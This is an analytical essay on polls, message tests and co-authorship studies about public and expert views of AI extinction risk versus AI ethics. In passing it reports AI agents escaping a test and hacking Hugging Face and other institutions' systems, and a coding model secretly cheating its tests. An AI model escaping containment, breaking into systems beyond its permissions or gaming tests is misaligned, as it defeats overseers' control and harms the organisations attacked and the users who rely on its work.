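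Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" went up after the extinction warnings, but interest in AI as a whole was rising too. The author therefore used a statistical model to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches for fourteen other topics, holding general interest in AI constant. For ten of them the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated effect was positive for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, and negative for copyright and "AI ethics". The negative effect on "AI ethics" was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it counts against the claim that the field lost no attention.

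Either way, the model works only if nothing except general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely. For instance, a Senate hearing that covers both extinction and copyright would prompt searches for both, and in the model, one kind of search would appear to cause the other.

The analysis also found that prominent critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings than before, and that their organisations kept receiving grants. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's DAIR Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two.

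These grants show that funding did not stop in the first few months. But foundations can take a long time to decide, so some of the 2023 grants may have been in preparation before the extinction statement appeared. Two large foundations are also a small sample. Most importantly, the trends can't show how much money or attention the critics would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. The warnings might have slowed growth in either, or they might have helped by leading people to seek out the critics.

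### What people say would make them act

Advocates have a more practical question about what to say if they want the public to demand regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

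They used maximum difference scaling. Each person saw four of the messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Over fifteen rounds, each person saw a typical message three or four times. Unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, this method makes people choose between messages, so one message can score higher only if others score lower.

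Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, with existential risk scoring lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their results when their abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", because it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

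Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about existential risk fail because people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations come from other areas of psychology, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested them on AI. The moderate score for weapons of mass destruction suggests that people can still respond somewhat to a danger that is deadly and remote from daily life.

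None of the six themes was algorithmic bias, so the test did not compare safety with ethics. The nearest theme, inequality, also did badly. The method only ranked messages against each other, so a message with a low score may still have an effect. It also relied on people's own predictions of what would move them. Campaigning on jobs, supposedly the best message, has a serious problem. In separate focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

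The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, which run public campaigns, and for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and they set out to find a way to mobilise people. But they are worried about extinction themselves, so they can't have been hoping for this result. They recommend starting from present harms because safety tests and audits required by law after a chatbot has harmed a child could later help against catastrophic risks. This is almost the reverse of what the critics feared in 2023. They admit the campaign could stall at something like age limits for chatbots.

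Their survey took place nine months before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If existential risk did badly because people had nothing to compare it to, it might do better now. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on how focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages about AI risk that July and August. The argument that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the escaped agents, and ended with future catastrophes.

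That suggests the escape has given advocates a way to move from talking about jobs to talking about extinction, but jobs and children still come first. Focus groups are small, and a successful sequence doesn't show how well its last part would work alone. The 2026 polls can't settle this either if they only measure how worried people are, because a danger can frighten more people than before and still do little to persuade them to write to Congress. Settling it would require testing the same 18 messages again.

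### A talk at Harvard

A live argument for extinction risk moved some listeners a good deal, though they were not typical members of the public. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

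In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members to estimate, before and after the event, the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both times. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

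| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed most, which makes sense because the information was new to them. The fall among experts comes from only two people, who called themselves experts, so this group may have little in common with the AI experts whose views barely changed after reading about safety.

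The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because 29 people raised their estimates and only 6 lowered them. Social pressure is harder to rule out. The answers were anonymous, but the audience had just spent an hour hearing about the danger and may have felt they knew which answer the speaker wanted. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. People who left early or skipped the second survey may also have been the least persuaded. Kestin and Soares, the moderator and the speaker, acknowledge the social pressure and the self-selection.

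The audience was highly self-selected. It started at 50%, while AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5% to a similar question, though theirs did not assume that companies would go unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares did not ask about bias or jobs, so it is unknown whether the people who became more worried about extinction became less worried about anything else.

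## 2025 to 2026: how separate the research fields are, and who can tell them apart

Safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with people from their own field, though the best-known measurement of this probably overstates how separate the two fields are. Few AI researchers overall name either extinction or bias as their biggest worry. No survey seems to test whether the public can tell the fields apart, so the claim that people can't rests on indirect evidence.

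### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. They searched 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then discarded matching papers whose main topic was something else, which left 6,442. Of these, 44.6% matched only safety terms and counted as pure safety, 45.9% matched only ethics terms and counted as pure ethics, and 9.5% matched both and counted as mixed.

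The 83.1% figure measures homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Suppose there are ten researchers, five in each field, and twelve pairs of them have written papers together. If ten of those pairs are within a field, homophily is 10/12, or 83%. Whether that is high depends on what chance would produce. Random pairing would give about 44%, because 20 of the 45 possible pairs are within a field. But with nine safety researchers and one ethics researcher, 36 of the 45 possible pairs would be within a field, so random pairing would give 80% and a result of 83% would mean very little. The real fields are of similar size, and when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels among the researchers, they almost never got a figure as high as 83.1%.

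The study labels researchers by their papers, including the joint ones, and shuffling can't fix the problem this creates. Suppose two people have written two papers at these conferences, both together and both about jailbreaking (tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules). The study counts them as safety researchers who each chose a colleague from their own field, whatever else they work on elsewhere. Someone with only safety papers can't have a co-author with only ethics papers, because their joint paper would appear in both records. If the study had counted only researchers whose papers were all in one field, homophily would have been 100% by definition.

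The links between fields must therefore come from authors who have written on both, whom the calculation assigned to the side they leaned towards. The published percentages fit this reading. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were to another safety researcher, and the equivalent for ethics was 68.2%. So for every 100 links within safety, there were about 77 within ethics and 36 between the fields, which means 83.1% of links (177 of 213) were within a field. That leaves no room for a third group, even though 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller say four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one field, but many of those people had probably written about both.

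The study left out everyone with only one paper, which removed 78% of the 20,690 authors. This probably lowered the figure. Two people whose only paper is a joint one always share a label, so including them would have added many links that stay within a field automatically. The exclusion also removed newcomers and people who crossed over once, such as a lawyer who joined a single safety project. (Including the lawyer wouldn't have helped, since her one paper would have made her a safety researcher.)

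Sorting by keyword may have pushed the figure the other way. A paper that matches a single term automatically counts as purely safety or purely ethics, and the keyword lists assign topics that both fields study to only one of them. "Explainability" is a safety term, though ethics researchers have long wanted companies to explain decisions to the people affected. "Meaningful human control" is an ethics term, though control is the central concern of alignment. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on papers they had classified by hand, the search found 91% of the safety papers but only 80% of the ethics papers, and it also returned many irrelevant ones. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, agreeing with each of two human checkers more than 90% of the time, but it couldn't recover papers the search had missed.

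The abstract says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results give that figure for authors. If A has written with B and B with C, a chain links A to C. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels gave a similar figure, 86.4%, so the result doesn't show that the links between these fields are unusually fragile. In any network of co-authors, a few very productive people connect almost everybody else.

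Some other results suggest that the fields are quite close. Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% of pairs within ethics. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another given ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that share an author, instead of people who share a paper, more than half of the links involving a safety paper led to an ethics paper. The fields are probably separate to some degree, but measuring how separate they are would require labels that don't depend on the joint papers, such as each researcher's department or the papers they wrote with other people.

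### How much of safety research is about extinction

The co-authorship study's abstract describes safety research as centred on very capable AI, deceptive behaviour and existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to that picture in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They reviewed the literature, most of it peer-reviewed, and found that safety researchers work on a wide range of risks at every stage of an AI system's life. They would like people to see AI safety as part of technological safety in general, but say they don't mean to play down existential risk.

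If *AI Safety for Everyone* is right, someone who thinks "AI safety" means stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice understands the field about as well as someone who thinks it means preventing a takeover. But the finding depends partly on which sources the review covered. The paper recommends that future reviews include more preprints, technical reports and online forum posts, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, said that its authors knew of no other technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, and that much of the thinking on the subject was still informal.

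It can also be hard to tell from a paper why someone wrote it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that many principles relevant to existential safety have present-day counterparts in ordinary safety and ethics work. A researcher who fears an AI takeover may therefore publish a paper on making image classifiers more reliable without mentioning extinction.

The keyword lists fit the broader view. The safety terms include "jailbreaking", "testing" and "human feedback", and only one of the eight groups of terms is about catastrophe. The 83.1% is therefore limited evidence about the quarrel of 2023. It compares users of two large technical vocabularies, and most of those who use the safety terms may have had no part in the extinction warnings.

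### What AI researchers worry about

In June and July 2024 a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed the 4,260 usable responses, about 4% of those invited. For the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", the researchers sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer.

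| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the last figure as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in media and policy. It shows that few researchers put extinction first, but not that the other 97% are unconcerned about it, because the question allowed only one answer. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance, the median in a 2023 survey, and still name misuse. Similarly, only 4.5% named bias, but that doesn't mean the rest think bias is unimportant.

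The 3% figure also depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. With 51 categories, the average one had under 3%. The coders counted existential risk separately from alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together these five categories come to at most 12%, more than any single category in the table. Bias, inequality and general ethical concerns come to at most 10.7%. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI.

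She also noticed that few of the people who wrote about misuse said what kind they meant. Similarly, the category for unspecified safety fears exists because some AI researchers, writing in their own words, used "safety" so loosely that a coder could not tell which danger they meant.

Answers also varied between groups. Women named bias about twice as often as men (8% against 4%). Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Researchers who didn't think it was inevitable were much more likely to worry about hype.

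The survey also asked researchers a question that Britain's Office for National Statistics had asked the public in 2023, which listed ways AI could harm people's lives. The researchers and the public had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed far more about benefits. Among the public, 36% didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public only from Britain, but O'Donovan and colleagues found that the British researchers did not differ much from the rest.

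Many AI experts don't know the vocabulary of alignment either. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, even if their final goals differ. Some may have known the idea without recognising the name. The sample is small, and even with random selection the margin of error would be about 8 points. Field found that the experts fell into two camps, which saw AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't, and which disagreed about how much safety research matters.

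A third survey's results look far more alarming. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in a Delphi study, where experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous answers and reasons. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Assuming no new precautions, the average chance they gave to catastrophic harm was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. It was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

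"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy, a threshold far short of extinction. The experts also rated each risk separately. When they had to pick three top concerns from the whole list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so both were popular choices but far from a consensus.

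The respondents also differed. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to anyone who had posted an AI paper, including scientists who only use AI in their work. The Delphi panel consisted of people who study or manage AI's harms, some of whom had nominated themselves. Panelists rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these panelists may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to consider extreme outcomes more likely than people with good forecasting records do.

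All three sets of results could therefore be true of the same person. She might think an AI-enabled cyberattack has a fair chance of costing the world $100 billion, never have heard of instrumental convergence, and name "fake news" as her biggest worry when surveyed.

### What other people know about the fields

No published survey seems to ask people what "AI alignment" means, whether they associate "AI safety" with extinction or with faulty products, or how either differs from "AI ethics", though a small one may exist. Public confusion about the fields is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, since researchers use the labels loosely and most AI experts in Field's survey didn't know a basic term. People may still know more than pollsters have asked about.

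The nearest evidence on public familiarity with the term "alignment" concerns the word "hallucinate". *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of Americans, found that 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up. The question explained the word, so some of them may have heard only that AI makes things up. The technical sense of "alignment" is almost certainly less familiar, because few people ever need it, while anyone who uses a chatbot can run into a hallucination.

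The same survey found that 41.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Anyone who took this literally would have little reason to expect there to be a field that studies AI systems with goals nobody intended. But some may only have meant that a chatbot does nothing until somebody types a request, which was true of most chatbots they had used.

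Other surveys measure knowledge of AI but not of the research fields. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans to rate their own knowledge of AI technology, and most called it basic or working. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) asked people in Britain whether they were aware of eight uses of AI. Someone could rate their knowledge highly and be aware of all eight uses without knowing that researchers work on alignment. Worry can't be used to measure knowledge either, because according to Dreksler and colleagues, people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it but can also be more concerned about certain risks.

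People will also answer questions about terms that nobody has explained to them. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports when US adults expect artificial general intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence. The survey deliberately left all three terms undefined to capture people's own understanding of them. The median respondent expected AI to become general first, and human-level and superhuman shortly afterwards, a sensible order that a respondent could have guessed from the names. A poll on whether governments should fund "AI alignment" would likewise produce a percentage, but it would be very weak evidence of whether people knew what they were supporting.

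Public support for the fields' goals seems to be high. TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* describes British polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 91% said AI systems must treat people fairly. When they had to make trade-offs, people put both fairness and safety ahead of economic gains. But respondents could have taken "safety" to mean anything from the reliability of a car to the survival of humanity.

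Pollsters could test whether people can tell the fields apart by varying the name used in a survey. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, once asked different respondents whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" need careful management, and found that the wording made no difference to the answers. A similar survey could give each respondent one of "AI safety research", "AI alignment research" and "AI ethics research", ask how much money it deserves, and then ask what they think its researchers do. If people described the same work under all three names, that would be direct evidence that they confuse the fields.

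The evidence is better on which dangers people think of unprompted. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans online in August 2025. Each read about one of 24 everyday uses of a fictional chatbot, such as contesting a parking ticket. About half read only about the use and said what might go wrong. The rest also read about a failure, such as a legal letter citing precedents that don't exist, and said how likely something similar was in real life.

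Of the answers about what might go wrong, 27.8% described poor output and 26.7% described hallucinations. People rarely mentioned malicious use or data collection by companies, although the researchers had written several of the situations with these in mind. One participant called AI "non biased and fact based". Yet people readily accepted some dangers once they had read about them. For instance, everyone who read about students using the chatbot to write their essays thought this was very likely.

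The participants knew chatbots unusually well, since 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the situations asked readers to imagine themselves as the user, which may have discouraged them from thinking of users who mean harm. A question about a parking ticket is even less likely to make anyone think of losing control of AI. The study therefore can't show whether people know more about alignment or about bias.

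People who use chatbots every day may become very good at catching the chatbots' mistakes but learn little about the problems that fairness and alignment researchers study. Li and colleagues think that people notice the failures they experience directly, in the answers a chatbot gives them. A lawyer, for example, can look up an invented precedent. But an applicant rejected by a biased hiring program sees only one decision, and it can take thousands to reveal the bias. Similarly, a customer whose new software passes every test has no reason to suspect that the model that wrote it cheated.

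## 2026: what the public says after AI agents broke out of tests

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task without a person directing each step. Neither company knew about the attack at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, mentions that agents from major technology firms also broke into other systems, including some at research institutions and government agencies.

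In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that the industry should slow down. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a new model over safety concerns.

A news story about a break-in at a named company is easier to follow than a hiring program's bias or a coding model's cheating, which few people ever see. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some of them probably exaggerated, since the question described the news to them. Respondents could also have heard about the calls for a slowdown without knowing what the agents did.

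### More people name AI unprompted

The best evidence that the public's view of AI changed comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risk. It has asked Americans five times to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. Anyone who lists AI counts as aware of the risk. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. Each survey had 300 respondents from Prolific, an opt-in panel. The shares in the table come from Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, and the z values are calculated from them.

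| Wave | Named AI | Change, in points | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 2.1 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | 1.1 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 2.8 |
| 2026 | 34% | +10 | 2.7 |

The z value is the size of a change measured in standard errors:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1−p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two waves, p is their average and n is the number of people in each wave. For the latest rise, z is 0.10/√(2 × 0.29 × 0.71/300) = 0.10/0.037 = 2.7, which is above the usual significance cutoff of 1.96. If awareness had not changed, sampling error would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred times.

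The rise from 12% to 15% is well short of that cutoff. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The extinction statement of May 2023 and the arguments that followed it came between those two measurements, so the warnings that made the most headlines that year had no detectable effect on this measure. The earlier rise, from 7% to 12%, came during the months after ChatGPT's release, including the first weeks after the pause letter.

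The title of the Observatory's post also says that "the curve is steepening", a conclusion that the data support less well and that the Observatory itself calls "somewhat more speculative". Awareness rose 9 points in the twenty months to December 2025, then 10 points in less than a year. If the last wave took place in August, the monthly rate rose from about 0.45 points to 1.25. But each rate comes from only two small surveys, and both depend on the December 2025 figure. If that figure was a little low by chance, the first rise would look too slow and the second too fast. Allowing for this shared figure, the difference between the rates has a z of about 1.4.

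The Observatory suspects that the summer's incidents and faster AI progress caused the latest rise. That is plausible, but two surveys aren't enough to separate one cause from another.

These calculations also assume random samples. Prolific's members may follow AI news more closely than other people, and some may have learned about the risk from earlier studies there, such as Hoes and Gilardi's. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself, partly because some respondents don't take the questions seriously. The trend is more reliable than the level, as long as the panel's membership hasn't changed much.

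When the Existential Risk Observatory published the December 2025 result, a reader objected that two people can both put AI in their top three and give it very different odds. The Observatory replied that it had also tried asking for probabilities, but many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no existential risk from AI. It added that few people have three other serious candidates for human extinction, so those who believe in the risk from AI will usually have room to list it. This is a good argument that the question doesn't undercount them, but someone who can think of only two ways for humanity to end still has a third line to fill, and may write down whatever has been in the news.

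### How 33% and 73% can both be right

Prompted questions produced much higher numbers than the Observatory's in some polls and about the same in others. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the highest, with 73% of Americans concerned about a threat to human survival. The poll sampled 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results of a poll that Politico commissioned from the British firm Public First. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a figure of 33% from a poll that ABC ran with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, which recruits its panel by probability sampling.

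| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high |

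Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to say yes to. It is about concern rather than likelihood, and about systems that "could potentially" be a threat, so someone who thinks the chance is 2% can reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". Politico's 63% includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk, and "moderate" was the most popular of the three answers. ABC's figure counts only people who called the risk high. (iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report that draws on the *Washington Post*, describes the answers in this poll as "high or very high".)

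The polls mostly agree when only the strongest answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's poll 38% were very concerned, in Politico's 37% thought the risk was significant or destruction almost certain, and in ABC's 33% saw a high risk. The questions differ enough that some of this agreement may be coincidence. Still, somewhat more than a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and another third or so seem willing to express some worry if the question makes it easy.

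ABC asked about four other risks in the same way, and all of them ranked above extinction, which 33% saw as a high risk. Of those polled, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% of growing economic inequality. A journalist who knew only that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival could easily conclude that this was their main fear about AI.

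Taken literally, Politico's 17% means that about one American in six thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Some may believe this, perhaps about the very distant future, since the published question has no time limit. Others may have picked the most extreme answer to show that they dislike AI. People who believed it would presumably rank AI among the most important political issues, but few voters did in a poll taken before the July attack. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list.

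By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and listed AI as a top issue. Another 4% listed AI but did not think extinction likely. In June, at least, about two-thirds of the voters who listed AI therefore seem to have had something less severe than extinction in mind, though that fraction is approximate because the figures are small and rounded.

### Trends that depend on which polls one picks

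These results can't be reliably compared with the polls of 2023, because the pollsters, samples and wording all differ. Concern appeared to rise, from the 46% of Americans who told YouGov in 2023 that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race to 73% in Quinnipiac's equivalent in 2026. But the share who thought extinction from AI was likely appeared to fall, from 44% who called it very or somewhat likely in YouGov's 2023 polling to 27% of voters who called it likely in June 2026. The differences in wording are substantial, since "could potentially threaten human survival" is a much weaker phrase than "end the human race".

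Even two polls that Ipsos took part in can give different results when their answer options differ. ABC found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Three weeks earlier, Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. The most likely explanation is that half of the Reuters respondents were unsure or did not answer, whereas almost everyone in ABC's poll chose a side, so ABC's 57% includes many people with weak opinions.

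Questions that pollsters repeat in the same form are more useful, and apart from the Observatory's series, the answers to those available changed little over the summer. The share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who saw a negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That was the highest figure since Reuters began asking in March, but the rise is within the margin of error for a change between two polls of this size, which is about 4 points. In March, Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. When Quinnipiac asked again in late September, 53% did.

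That second pair of figures bears on the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi showed people five headlines, but in the summer of 2026 Americans had months of real ones about AI escaping control. If such news made people forget about the harm AI might do in their own lives, the share expecting that harm should have fallen. It moved 2 points, well within sampling error. This isn't a strong test, because there was no control group of Americans who missed the news, and with samples of about 1,200 the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. Other events might have pushed the share up while the news about AI escaping control pushed it down.

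Worry about jobs also persisted. In March, Quinnipiac University found that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to cut jobs. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that in June 53% feared someone in their household could lose work, with little difference by age, gender or education. In ABC's October poll, job losses ranked second to hacking. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but nothing in the results suggests that fear of extinction had replaced fear of unemployment.

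### Misuse by people or AI acting alone

Someone who tells a pollster that AI threatens humanity may be imagining a terrorist using a chatbot or an AI system that its makers no longer control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

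CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. People feared such misuse before the summer's incidents. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years, and 43% thought it very likely.

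Misuse still came first in September, which is a little surprising because the summer's biggest AI story was about agents acting without orders. But people have long experience of other people doing harm with new technology, and almost none of machines doing harm on their own. Without an earlier poll that used Quinnipiac's question, nobody can say whether 33% was a large increase.

Alignment in its original sense addresses the fear of AI acting by itself. It does less about misuse, the fear that most people chose, because a system that faithfully carries out a criminal's instructions is doing what its user intends. Preventing misuse also takes refusals, security and control over who gets access to dangerous capabilities, all of which belong to AI safety in the wider sense.

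Some questions could be measuring either of the two fears. The risk ABC's respondents feared most was "AI hacking secure computer systems". Someone who had read about Hugging Face might picture an agent breaking in without permission, while someone whose bank account had been emptied might picture a thief using AI, and both would say the risk was high.

Support for keeping AI under control is very high, however people imagine the danger. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Eight in ten Americans thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. This is close to the aim of alignment research, and respondents didn't need to know the word "alignment" to support it.

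People readily agree with a goal when no trade-off is mentioned, and hardly anyone wants AI out of control. Still, respondents did not support every goal equally. According to AP, about as many wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. "Human control" is also ambiguous. A patient who wants a doctor, not a program, to decide on her treatment could call human control extremely important without ever having thought about runaway AI.

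Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to that. Depending on the question, a pollster could record him as worried about jobs, extinction or control.

Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is a better test because it includes a trade-off. Eighty-six percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed this. As in other polls, though, respondents could take "safety" to mean many things.

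### Bias is missing from the lists

Bias is not among the five risks that ABC News reports, nor among the six government priorities in AP's account of the AP-NORC poll, which were human control, workers, the environment, the economy, innovation and competition with China. The closest item in either poll is economic inequality in ABC's, which 54% called a high risk, 21 points more than extinction. But inequality is a different problem from bias, since a hiring program could reject Black applicants unfairly without changing the gap between rich and poor.

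Bias has usually ranked in the middle or lower half of the list when researchers have offered it as an option. It ranked three places above superintelligence in Travis M.'s survey and slightly above extinction among US voters in 2023. If the incidents in the summer of 2026 did not change that order, bias might have scored between a third and a half in ABC's poll, but this is a guess.

A poll that leaves out bias can't show whether people care about it. Americans might well want fair AI as much as the British people whom the Ada Lovelace Institute polled. Pollsters have room for only a few items and naturally choose the ones in the news, so agenda-setting can influence the people who write polls before it influences those who answer them. A member of Congress who read the October results would have learned what voters thought about hacking, jobs, data centres and extinction, but not about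 biased hiring.

The critics of 2023 could call this omission a small example of the distraction they described, since a questionnaire has limited room, though a reader's capacity for worry may not. To prove it, they would have to show that the question about extinction replaced one about bias. The questions about data centres, which took up a good part of ABC's poll, could equally have done so. The omission also makes it harder to tell whether alarming news about runaway AI makes the public care less about discrimination, because that requires asking about discrimination in the same words before and after the news. The summer of 2026 was an unusually good opportunity to do this.

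Other immediate harms drew more concern in the spring. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll from April 2026 in which 63% of registered voters said AI mostly hurt privacy and 13% said it helped. The figures were 56% and 21% for job creation, and 42% and 27% for the national economy.

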